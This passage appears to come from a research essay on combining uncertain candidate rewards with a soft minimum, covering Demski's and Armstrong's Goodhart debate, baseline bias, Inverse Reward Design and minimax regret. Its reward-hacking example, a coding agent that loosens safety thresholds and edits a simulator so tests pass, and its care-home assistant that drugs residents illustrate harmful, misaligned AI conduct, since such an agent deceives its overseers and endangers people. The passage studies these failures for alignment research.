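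Convexity, the other property in that description, favours compromise. Suppose two equally weighted candidates score one plan at 4 and −2, and another at −2 and 4. At T = 1, each plan has a soft minimum of −1.3. If the agent can carry out half of each plan, and both candidates score this blend at 1, its soft minimum is 1. Armstrong's conservative mix of happy humans and videos works similarly.

### Where the formula comes from

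Economists and engineers used this formula long before anyone applied it to candidate rewards. In finance, the soft minimum with its sign reversed is the entropic risk measure. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) traces it to Gerber's work on insurance premiums and to a type of risk aversion described by Arrow and Pratt. Someone with this risk aversion judges a gamble the same way however rich they are. If T is $1,000, they would pay up to $434 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000. They know the odds and what money is worth to them, and are uncertain only about how the coin will land.

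*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to a model's errors on its training examples, which involves no uncertainty of this kind. One setting minimises the average error, and another minimises the largest. By choosing the setting, the developer decides how much weight to give the examples that the model handles worst.

The adversary is part of the original motivation for robust control. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has an approximate model of the world and fears that the data come from a distorted version of it. A central bank might have such a model of inflation. The KL divergence limits how large a distortion the bank has to worry about.

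Hansen and Sargent's later paper, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separates two doubts that lead to the same formula. A decision maker may trust every model on a list but not the weights assigned to them, or may suspect that the models are wrong. Soft-minimum reward aggregation resembles doubt about the weights, because the adversary can increase the weight on any candidate on the list but cannot add a new one.

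Economists call uncertainty about the odds themselves ambiguity. In a standard example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices, because the first implies it is below a third and the second implies it is above.

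Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, explain such choices in two steps. The person works out a bet's expected utility for each possible mixture of balls, then passes these values through a curve that gives extra importance to low ones and averages the results. The weights in the average represent the person's beliefs about the urn, and the curve represents how much they dislike not knowing the mixture. Likewise, in the soft minimum, the p_i represent beliefs and T represents the dislike of not knowing. Larry Epstein challenged the model in 2010 with further thought experiments, and a reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, maintains that they leave this separation intact.

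The soft minimum corresponds to an exponential curve. In a working version of their paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) prove that only a straight line or an exponential curve ensures that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two options never changes which one the person prefers.

The sum of logarithms in Armstrong's conservative mix can rank options differently when the same amount is added to every value, as one of their examples shows. Suppose one option is worth 0.18 under both of two possibilities, and another is worth 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. The sum of logarithms ranks the first option higher, but if 50 is added to every value, it ranks the second higher. With a soft minimum, adding 50 doesn't change the ranking.

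As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the smooth model approaches maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. This rule judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues object that if the set contains every distribution the person thinks possible, the rule ignores how plausible each one is. They compare an option worth 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 or 3.4 under four distributions with one worth 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin ranks them equally because their lowest values are the same, and with equal weights their averages are the same too. A soft minimum ranks the first option higher at every finite temperature above zero because its values are less spread out. At T = 1, the soft minimum is 2.29 for the first option and 2.14 for the second.

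Hansen and Sargent also describe an adversary who faces no penalty but must keep the weights within a fixed KL divergence of the originals. Unlike a temperature, this limit has no units. In the care home, any limit between about 0.02 and 0.26 leads the assistant to choose the schedule, even if the designer multiplies every score by ten. But within that range the adversary cannot put all the weight on C, so C has no veto. If the drugs scored high enough under A and B, the assistant would use them however much they reduced residents' control over their day.

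The arguments behind these theories only partly apply to rewards. Most of the theories concern uncertainty about states of the world, such as the colour of a ball or next year's inflation, which data can often reduce. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth model a foundation for the case where the decision maker believes observation could reveal the true probabilities. The care home's training examples cannot reveal the true reward in this way.

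The theories also assume that the person has a single utility function, so a loss of 12 means the same thing whichever distribution is right. But candidate rewards are alternative utility functions, so someone has to decide how much a point of each is worth before a soft minimum can weigh 10 points of smiling against 12 points of lost control. None of these theories explains how to do that.

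## Does softening bring back proxy maximisation?

Softening brings back proxy maximisation at a high enough temperature. The care-home assistant goes back to putting drugs in the food once T passes about 31, because its soft minimum is then close to the weighted average. At lower temperatures, the answer depends on why averaging goes wrong. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described the problems with averaging in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's proposal that an AI should average over everything people might want. Demski's argument concerns plain averages, and parts of it fail for a soft minimum.

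### Demski's case against averaging

Demski suspects that if optimising a roughly correct proxy is dangerous, then optimising an average of such proxies is dangerous too, because the average is also a roughly correct proxy. The average may be closer to the truth than any single proxy, so it may take more optimisation to make it fail, but Demski suspects that it would still fail about as badly in the end.

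Giving the true reward a reasonable weight does not prevent this, because the weight sets the rate at which the AI trades one candidate off against another and does not reserve a share of the resources for any of them. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes between 0 and 1, and the true reward has a weight of 40%. An outcome that scores 0 under the true reward and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, while the opposite outcome averages 0.4, so the AI gives up everything people want. Demski concludes that only a weight above one half guarantees that the AI considers the true reward at all. Even that is enough only because the scores share an upper limit. Without one, a true reward with a weight of 90% can still lose 10 points whenever the other candidates gain more than 90.

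Averaging also gives the AI no particular reason to satisfy several candidates at once. Demski's example is an AI that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. It could make a hybrid "stapleclip" that counts as both, but this might be much larger than either. Suppose the AI has 100 units of metal, and a paperclip or staple takes one unit while a stapleclip takes 2.5. It can make 40 stapleclips, which score 40 under both candidates. If it makes only paperclips, it scores 100 or nothing, which averages 50. Making 50 of each also averages 50, so the AI has no reason to prefer the even split, and if the weight on paperclips rises to 51%, it makes only paperclips.

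In the discussion below the post, Demski explains why an AI would run into such choices. All the plausible candidates fit the same human feedback, so they mostly agree about plans similar to those people have already judged. They disagree much more about unfamiliar plans, and there are far more of those. An AI searching for the highest average will therefore tend towards unfamiliar plans, and may settle on one that scores very low under some candidates if the rest score it high enough to compensate. The shared feedback also helps somewhat, since it is hard to make a plan score very low under one candidate without affecting its score under similar ones. Demski thinks this overlap could be worth formalising but doubts that it is enough.

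### What a finite temperature changes

Demski's opening suspicion applies at every temperature. A soft minimum gives each outcome a single number, as an average does, and nobody has checked that number for every outcome the AI could bring about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under their assumptions, a very capable agent maximising a fixed reward defined on outcomes leaves people worse off than random behaviour would, unless the reward carries an enormous amount of information about what people want. Describing one acceptable future in full might take terabytes. Any particular future will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of them.

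The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other, which is much too pessimistic about human values. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Both versions assume that the designer fixes the reward without any information about the agent's environment. An average meets this condition even if each candidate is shifted to score the result of doing nothing as zero, because the shifts only subtract a constant from the average and change no decision. With a soft minimum, the shifts do change decisions, and they depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is a fact about its environment. The theorem therefore does not cover a soft minimum measured from such a baseline, and whether one is safe remains open.

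The threshold of one half still partly holds. Take the scores between 0 and 1 again, with a weight of 10% on the true reward. At any temperature above zero, a soft minimum still prefers the outcome that scores 0 under the true reward and 1 under the others to the opposite outcome. But lowering the temperature makes it easier for a compromise to beat both. A compromise that scores the same under every candidate has to score above 0.9 to win under an average, above 0.84 under a soft minimum at T = 1, above 0.23 at T = 0.1, and above zero under a hard minimum.

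When doing nothing is an option, the veto threshold, T log(1/p_i), also limits how much the AI can sacrifice under any one candidate, however many plans it searches through. An average has no such limit, so softening differs from averaging in kind here, provided that the true reward is on the list. But the limit has to be small compared with what is at stake. For a weight of one third and T = 25, it is about 27, and a loss that large could be a catastrophe.

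The paperclip example comes out quite differently. With equal weights, making 50 of each has a soft minimum of 50 at every temperature, while making only paperclips has a soft minimum of 6.9 at T = 10. If paperclips have a weight p and staples have the rest, the best number of paperclips is

50 + (T/2) log( p / (1 − p) )

up to a maximum of 100. At T = 10 and a weight of 51%, the AI makes 50.2 units of paperclips and 49.8 of staples. A weight of 90% raises the paperclips to 61. Staples disappear completely at a temperature of about 2,500 in the first case and 46 in the second. Softening therefore does bring back the extreme policy, and it does so sooner when one candidate is much more plausible than the other.

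Doubling the metal doubles both of those temperatures. At a fixed temperature, an AI with more resources divides them more evenly, because abandoning staples lowers the staple candidate's score by more. Demski expected averages to fail as optimisation becomes more powerful, but in this example the soft minimum becomes safer. It would not if the staple candidate's scores had an upper limit.

Demski mentions another rule that never abandons a candidate. It raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which is a weighted version of Armstrong's sum of logarithms. With a weight of 51% on paperclips, the AI puts 51 units into them, so under this rule a weight is a share of the resources.

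### Building caution into the candidates

Armstrong defends averaging in several posts, some of them written before Demski's. He thinks averaging looks reckless mainly because designers leave out things they know. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, the post that Demski was answering, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot crossing a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses a point for every turn it spends away from the flag, and it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies. The robot then goes around the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had not thought to mention.

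They could instead treat the baby as one example of things a robot should not crush. Armstrong fills the grid with six types of object and doesn't specify their values. From other labelled examples, the robot has learned that people value about one type in six, and that crushing a valued object loses 10 points. Crushing an unknown object therefore has an expected loss of about 1.7 points. The robot's best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected loss of 12.3 points. It goes around the others without knowing which ones people value.

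People may also underestimate how many types of object they value. In a second version, they value one type in three, but they first say one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six. Because every correction goes in the same direction, the robot raises its estimate straight to one in three. An unknown object now has an expected cost of 3.3, and the robot's new route crosses only one such object.

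A soft minimum could have produced the same detour. With the same estimate of one in six and T = 5.7, it would also give each unknown object a penalty of 3.3. Armstrong's method is easier to check, because people can compare an estimate of how many objects matter with what they later complain about, and they can't check a temperature that way. But his method works only because the robot already knows that objects on the grid are the sort of thing people might value. Wei Dai also worried in the comments that an AI which never resolves its uncertainty could waste vast resources on values people do not hold.

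In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that some extreme policies are not mistakes. A robot starts in the middle of three squares. One candidate reward gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot gives 50.1% of the weight to the first candidate, so it goes left and stays there. This looks like a Goodhart effect, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the second candidate irrelevant. But Armstrong argues that someone who cared only about the right square would have approved of the policy before knowing which candidate would get the higher weight, because an even chance of getting every point is better than having the robot move back and forth and waste half its turns in the middle.

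Instead of shuttling, the robot could cross once, halfway through 100 turns, and score 50 under one candidate and 49 under the other. Its average would be about 49.5, compared with 50.1 for staying on the left. A robot using a soft minimum would choose to cross at any temperature below about 2,000, giving up about 0.6 points on average to avoid a gamble between 100 and 0. Avoiding that gamble has no benefit if every point is worth the same.

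Armstrong suggests that people dislike such gambles because they know that what they value has diminishing returns. Doubling friendship would not make up for losing all fun. Once the candidate rewards reflect this, maximising their average no longer leads to extreme behaviour. When Armstrong makes the value of another turn on a square fall very slowly, to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, the robot keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever their weights.

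Armstrong concludes that an average is reasonably safe if the candidates' scores are on comparable scales and include any diminishing returns, and if the true reward is on the list without a penalty for being complicated. He thinks the last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple rewards and human values are not simple.

It also helps if good compromises exist. If the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 per turn under one candidate and 0.5 under the other, that square's average of 0.60 beats the left square's 0.50. When candidates directly oppose each other, compromises between them are poor, and a small change in the weights can swing the AI from one extreme to the other.

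In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong replies that the threshold of one half depends on the assumption that true value falls roughly in proportion to the resources the AI takes away. If true value instead collapses when any key variable is lost, the AI has a strong reason to keep all the key variables, even when the true reward has a low weight.

The claim rests on a model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An AI has a budget of 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows that people care about five of them. If its goal includes only those five, it spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. The AI then learns that people also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. When its goal is the average of the variables that matter, it raises many more variables, but barely raises the "stiff" ones, which take 40 times as much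 of the budget to raise.

In the last version, the outcome is only as good as the lowest variable that people care about. The AI still averages over the possible sets of 100 variables. With a single stiff variable, there is a 90% chance that nobody cares about it, and the AI puts little into raising it. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is nearly 99%. Because each candidate is itself a minimum, the AI then raises all 1,005 variables together, much as it would under a hard minimum.

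Armstrong later put the idea to Demski in terms of soft minima, saying that if the true reward resembles a soft minimum over some features of the world, the best approximation is a soft minimum over all the features that might matter, with different weights. His approach and soft-minimum aggregation then differ mainly in where they apply caution. Armstrong builds it into the candidate rewards and averages them, whereas soft-minimum aggregation applies it when combining the candidates, whatever they are.

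Armstrong's approach fails if even one candidate lacks the caution. When the true reward has a weight of 10%, averaging protects it only if its collapse exceeds nine times the other candidates' average gain. In the model, the budget and diminishing returns keep those gains small. But a candidate that counts videos of happy people, with no limit on its score, could still gain enough to outweigh the true reward's collapse. A soft minimum would prevent this without anyone having to correct the video candidate first.

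### What a minimum gives up

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, written in 2021, Armstrong turns from defending averages to attacking minima. He sorts the variables that people might care about into three groups. Some are valuable in proportion to how much there is of them. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and without them the valuable ones count for nothing. The third group, which includes suffering, is disastrous if it goes far below zero. The AI knows how many variables in each group really matter, but not which. Each possible selection is a candidate, with the score

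(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of exp(−v) over the disaster variables v)

The average and the hard minimum treat the disaster variables similarly, since both penalise a very negative one exponentially. They differ most over the necessary variables. If one in ten of the listed variables is truly necessary, losing any one of them reduces the total value by a tenth under the average, while the hard minimum treats each as if it were certainly necessary. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion listed variables is necessary, but an agent using the hard minimum will not risk any of them.

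The problem is worse if one of those variables is already below zero. The candidate that needs it scores nothing however much value there is elsewhere, so the rest has no effect on the hard minimum. The AI would reduce all other value, however great, to just above zero for a minuscule chance of repairing that variable.

Softening fixes this only for moderate stakes. Suppose everything else is worth 1,000 and T = 1. The candidate that needs the broken variable has a weight of one in a trillion trillion, so the soft minimum can't rise above 55.3, and most of the 1,000 makes no difference to it. The AI would let total value fall from 1,000 to 60 for a one-in-5,000 chance of a repair. If everything else were worth only 50, the soft minimum would be almost exactly 50, and the AI would not give up any noticeable part of it at those odds. Armstrong's objection therefore still applies at any finite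 temperature, but only when the value at stake is well above the veto threshold.

Armstrong argues more generally that a designer who has a good reason for using a minimum can build that reason into the average. If averaging causes a problem, the designer can ask how bad it is and how much would be worth giving up to avoid it, then adjust the candidates accordingly. If a theorem shows that a minimum limits the damage, the designer can use the theorem to design a better average. He says this argument is not fully proved. He also allows that people may be bad at accounting for all their preferences, in which case a minimum could be safer in practice.

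For a soft minimum, the argument is exactly right when the AI chooses between definite actions. Ranking actions by their soft minimum gives the same order as ranking them by the average of −exp(−u_i/T), so the soft minimum is an average of candidates whose losses the designer has made steeper. Armstrong's own average already contains this curve, since each disaster variable contributes −exp(−v), the form that a soft minimum has at T = 1. Choosing a temperature is therefore a value judgement about how quickly further losses get worse. The curve adds diminishing returns, which raw counts of smiles or videos lack. If the candidates' scores already include diminishing returns, the curve counts them twice, and the AI turns down trades that it should accept.

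### The landmine objection

A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post objected that averaging can fail when an opponent decides what is true. In the commenter's example, a vehicle must cross ground where an enemy has buried a limited number of landmines, some of which may be duds. Every route passes over places where a mine could be. A driver who can predict the enemy's choices can take the route with the lowest expected damage. If the driver can't predict them, and the enemy wants to do as much damage as possible, the driver needs game theory, which involves looking for the worst possible arrangement of mines and so looks more like taking a minimum than an average.

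Part of the objection holds up, as a small example shows. A driver must choose between two roads, one of which has a mine. Hitting the mine loses 100 points, and taking the east road loses 2 because it is longer. A driver who considers both mine positions equally likely and averages always goes west, because the expected loss is 50 instead of 52. An enemy who knows this puts the mine on the west road, and the driver loses 100. A driver who uses a hard minimum does no better if he has to pick one road. He also goes west, because the worst possible loss is 100 there and 102 on the east road.

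Tossing a coin solves the problem, because the expected loss is then 51 wherever the mine is. A hard minimum selects the coin toss if random choices are allowed and each candidate scores them by expected value. An average can't single it out, even with perfectly chosen weights. With a 51% weight on the mine being in the west, both roads have an expected loss of 51, as does every mixture of them, so the average doesn't favour the coin toss over going west every time. This advantage of a minimum can't be fully built into an average. Demski made a related point about opponents, who are hard to deal with unless the AI sometimes acts at random.

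A soft minimum lies in between. With equal weights on the two positions, the driver goes west with probability 50% plus T/50 percentage points. At T = 10 this is 50.2%, almost the ideal coin toss. At T = 500 it is 60%, and an enemy who knows this can raise the expected loss to 60.8. At T = 2,500 and above, the driver always goes west.

It is harder to say who the adversary would be when the uncertainty is about a goal. Residents of a care home do not change what they want in order to defeat the assistant's plan. Hahami and colleagues write that a hard minimum suits an adversary with essentially no constraints, which for a language model means expecting the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. That is a strong assumption when the designers tried to describe what they wanted. Demski answers that the adversary need not exist, because seeking a guarantee that holds whichever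 candidate is true leads to the same calculation as playing against someone who picks the worst one. This justifies a minimum only for someone who wants such a guarantee enough to accept worse average performance.

Real opponents sometimes matter. A supplier who learned that the assistant counts smiles could sell the home whatever produces them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that plan for the worst case, partly because of problems like this, in which other agents form expectations about an AI's behaviour and respond to them. The model with 1,005 variables has no opponents, as its author conceded when a reader asked.

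### When the true reward is missing

Demski's deepest objection is that the list of candidates may not include the truth. An AI is a small part of the world it is trying to describe, so the world is more complicated than any set of possibilities the AI can work with. People may not even have a single true reward. If the list doesn't include the truth, most of the usual guarantees for averaging no longer hold, and new evidence may never lead the AI to settle on an answer.

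A team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, worked through examples of this in its 2023 *AISC team report*. In one, each action's proxy score contains a random error whose typical size varies between actions. The highest proxy scores come mostly from actions with large errors, so the best choices are actions with moderately high scores. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed can allow for this and avoid the Goodhart effect. An agent that estimates the distribution wrongly maximises a proxy for the correct average, so the original problem recurs one level up. Making the agent uncertain about its own estimates only moves the problem up another level.

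A soft minimum is less sensitive than an average to errors in the weights. If a designer gives the true reward a thousandth of the weight it should have, its influence on an average falls a thousandfold, while the veto threshold of a soft minimum rises by only 6.9 T. But if the true reward is missing, its weight is zero and log(1/p_i) is infinite, so the soft minimum sets no limit on how low the true reward can fall, at any temperature.

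Armstrong's response is to define the true reward as the result of a specified process for working out what people want. The true reward is then on the list by definition, as long as the list contains everything the process could produce. An agent using a hard minimum over such a list would probably do nothing. A soft minimum could work better, since even with a million equally weighted candidates, each could still veto losses of 13.8 T. Demski doubted that anyone could build so large a list in practice.

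Another approach is to let each candidate leave some questions open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly between options. Each of its hypotheses describes only part of the environment, and an adversary fills in the rest in any way that fits. A hypothesis can then be true without being complete, and worst-case reasoning can handle what it leaves open, which averaging over complete descriptions cannot do. The learner aims to do nearly as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. In one class of these problems, its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. However, the learner gets feedback on its choices, while the care-home assistant may never find out how it scored under the true reward.

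None of this protects a feature that every candidate leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about proxies that omit some features of the world. If resources are limited and increasing any feature uses more of them, maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. The AI can keep cutting an omitted feature until then and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

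In Neth's example, people care about happiness and beauty, and the best achievable mix has about 3.3 of each, totalling 6.6. An AI that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2. Omitting a feature therefore does harm only if the world already contains enough of it to be worth protecting, which Neth considers plausible.

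The theorem also covers soft minima. If every candidate rises with the features it includes and doesn't depend on any others, then at any temperature above zero their soft minimum rises with every feature included in at least one candidate and doesn't depend on the rest. A feature that appears in only one candidate still gets some protection, but one that appears in none falls to its minimum.

Candidates can also include the right things but share a mistake about them. If every candidate overrates an action by the same amount, the soft minimum overrates it by that amount too, whatever the temperature. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar point about disagreement between learned evaluators, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators did not prevent a late collapse in accuracy. Marklund and colleagues describe how this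 could happen at an electricity company whose coding agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Splitting the reward into two candidates would not help, because both scores rise while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

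The care-home assistant could make the same kind of mistake if it were able to cancel the residents' hospital appointments. The residents would report being happier, smile more and have more of the day to themselves. None of the three candidates measures health, so the plan scores 3 under all of them. Its soft minimum is therefore 3 at every temperature, which is higher than the schedule or the drugs score at any temperature. The plan also scores highest under the hard minimum.

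One commenter on Demski's post pointed out that the list can prevent this without containing the exact truth, as long as some candidate gives a low score to every plan that people's real preferences would rule out. With a soft minimum, that score also has to be low enough. If the designer adds a candidate for health with a weight of 1%, and it gives the cancelled appointments −20 and the schedule zero, the assistant leaves the appointments alone only at temperatures below about 6. The assistant had been safe up to about 31 when it didn't have the option of cancelling them.

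## Does a soft minimum favour the status quo?

A soft minimum favours whichever outcome the designer chose as the baseline, and does so more strongly at low temperatures. If the baseline is the present state of affairs, the soft minimum is biased towards the status quo.

This example uses the care home without the token gesture, at T = 0.3. Relative to the old routine, the new activity schedule scores 2, 1 and −0.5 under reported happiness (A), smiling (B) and control over the day (C). Its soft minimum is −0.17, so the assistant keeps the old routine. If the home had instead adopted the schedule years ago and the designer took that as the baseline, going back to the old routine would score −2, −1 and 0.5. Its soft minimum would be −1.68, so the assistant would keep the schedule. The two cases have the same candidates, weights and temperature and differ only in the baseline.

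An assistant that maximised the average would choose the schedule in both homes, because switching to it has an average value of 0.83 and switching away from it has an average value of −0.83. A soft minimum is never higher than the average, so it can be negative for both switches.

This can also preserve a disastrous status quo. Suppose a previous manager already puts mood drugs in the food, and the designer uses that as the baseline. Stopping the drugs scores −10, −10 and 12, which averages −2.67. The soft minimum is lower still, so the assistant keeps drugging the residents at every temperature. In a drug-free home, the same assistant would refuse to start drugging them at any temperature below about 31.

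The formula shows where the bias comes from. If candidate i gives the baseline a score of b_i, measuring from the baseline replaces u_i with u_i − b_i:

−T log( Σ p_i exp(−(u_i − b_i) / T) ) = −T log( Σ p_i exp(b_i / T) exp(−u_i / T) )

Choosing a baseline therefore in effect multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(b_i/T), which gives more influence to the candidates that rate the baseline highly. At T = 1, using the drugs as the baseline multiplies the weights of A and B by about 22,000 and divides C's by about 163,000. In an average, the b_i only subtract the same constant from every option, so the ranking doesn't change.

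### A robot that had never seen lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, when they built a robot that planned with many candidate rewards at once. They treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on a training map of grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward scores arbitrarily because she never considered it.

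The robot should realise that the training map says nothing about lava. A reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour there as the one Alice wrote, so both are plausible readings of what she meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

In this formula, w lists the weight that a possible true reward gives each feature, such as grass or dirt. The vector φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot encounters on the training map when it follows Alice's written reward. A larger β means that the robot assumes Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then uses the formula to give each possible w a probability. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written, so the researchers used two approximations. In the first, they took a sample of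 those rewards. In the second, they treated the behaviour produced by her written reward as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and inferred her goal from those demonstrations.

The robot draws a sample of these candidates and takes the path with the best worst-case score. Planning with the average of the candidates would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with a single average reward.

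The researchers tested the robot in Lavaland, a grid world where lava covers 5% of each test map and none of the training map. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers. Alice either fitted a reward directly to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to recognise that terrain and attached rewards to its output.

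The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, and it avoided lava reliably when it had simple terrain features. Fitting the reward to the raw numbers gave similar results. Both robots entered lava much more often with the classifier, which sometimes labelled a lava square as the target before the robot could be uncertain about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. The training map contained no gold either, so some candidate reward functions give it a low score. Softening the minimum may not help, because when the robot has no evidence about a new kind of terrain, the candidates that penalise it may balance equally plausible ones that reward it. The average is then zero, and the soft minimum is below zero at every temperature.

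### Which baseline worked best?

The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* explains why the worst-case rule needs a reference point. Suppose the robot has two actions, and the designer shifts the features so that they are all zero for the second action. Every candidate then scores that action as zero, and the robot chooses it unless the first action is better under every candidate. This is the unanimity condition again, but the favoured action need not be inaction. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the robot could favour almost any action.

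The researchers compared three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting state a score of zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. The second uses the average features the robot would have encountered on the training map, so the robot tries to match its usual experience. The third takes the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all possible paths and subtracts it from each candidate's scores. The best paths dominate that sum, so the robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

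The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route despite the lava. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot in a place with no familiar routes would have nothing to match.

Results depended even more on whether the robot found the worst candidate for the whole path, or found the worst candidate for each step and added up the scores. Suppose two steps score 3 and −2 under one candidate, and −2 and 3 under another. The whole path scores 1 under both, so its minimum is 1. Taking the minimum at each step gives −2 twice, for a total of −4.

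The step-by-step rule is more conservative, and it avoided lava and misleading squares much more reliably. The researchers suspect this is because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates. Under the step-by-step rule, one sampled candidate can penalise lava and another can penalise a different hazard, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single candidate that gets every type of terrain right. The extra caution therefore made up for gaps in the sample, but it also means rejecting paths like the one above, which both candidates favour.

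### Penalising harm without rewarding benefit

A baseline can produce inaction even without a minimum over the candidates. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, study an agent that acts first and leaves the world to others, without knowing exactly what they want. It has a list of functions V, each of which says how well things would go for someone from a given state, and a probability for each. One of their rules gives the agent credit for its final state s′ relative to the initial state s₀ as follows:

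Σ P(V) min( V(s′), V(s₀) )

The agent's reward falls if it makes things worse under some V, but it gets nothing extra for making things better than they were at the start.

In one of their examples, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. An agent that maximises the plain average leaves the doll close to most of them. An agent that maximises the worst case leaves it where the furthest one has the shortest possible walk. The agent that follows the formula above leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put one of the others at a disadvantage. That formula takes an average but caps each term at the baseline, whereas the worst-case rule has no baseline.

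In the care home, this rule would turn the schedule's scores into 0, 0 and −0.5, and the token gesture's into three zeros. No action could beat doing nothing, however much good it did. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' agent still acts because it also earns a reward for its own task, and the formula only limits how it does that task.

### Measuring from the best option instead

Minimax regret doesn't need a baseline. An action's regret under a candidate is the gap between its score and the best score any available action gets under that candidate. The agent picks the action whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores leaves these gaps unchanged, so the placement of that candidate's zero doesn't affect the choice.

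| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Token gesture | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| New activity schedule | 8 | 9 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Mood drugs | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

The assistant chooses the schedule, which the hard minimum rejected. Under this rule, missing a benefit counts as much as causing a loss, so doing nothing has no special advantage.

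Unfortunately, this gives exaggerated scores a lot of influence. If the drugs scored 100 under A and B instead of 10, the schedule's largest regret would be 99 while the drugs' would still be 12.1, so the assistant would drug the residents. It switches to the drugs once they score more than 13.1 under A and B. A hard minimum rejects the drugs whatever they score there, because their loss under C is still 12.

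Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the assistant could also end all fixed routines, which scores −14, −14 and 10 relative to doing nothing. Its largest regret is 24, more than any other option's, so the assistant won't choose it. But adding this option raises the best score under C to 10, which increases the schedule's largest regret to 10.5. The token gesture of wishing everyone a good morning still has a largest regret of 9.9, so the assistant now chooses it instead of introducing the schedule.

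A designer can soften minimax regret by using a soft minimum with each candidate's best available score as its baseline, b_i. With the original four options, the assistant then chooses the schedule at low temperatures but switches to the drugs at about T = 6.3. When the baseline was doing nothing, it did not switch until about T = 31. A temperature that is safe with one baseline can therefore be dangerous with another.

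### Regret and the mouse in the maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax regret as a way to stop their mouse from learning to go to the corner of a maze instead of the cheese. An adversary looks for training mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. A mouse that goes to the corner regardless of the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

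They prove that a mouse can come very close to the best average reward in training and still pursue the corner, if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the mouse's largest regret is instead within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward after training is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the same mazes.

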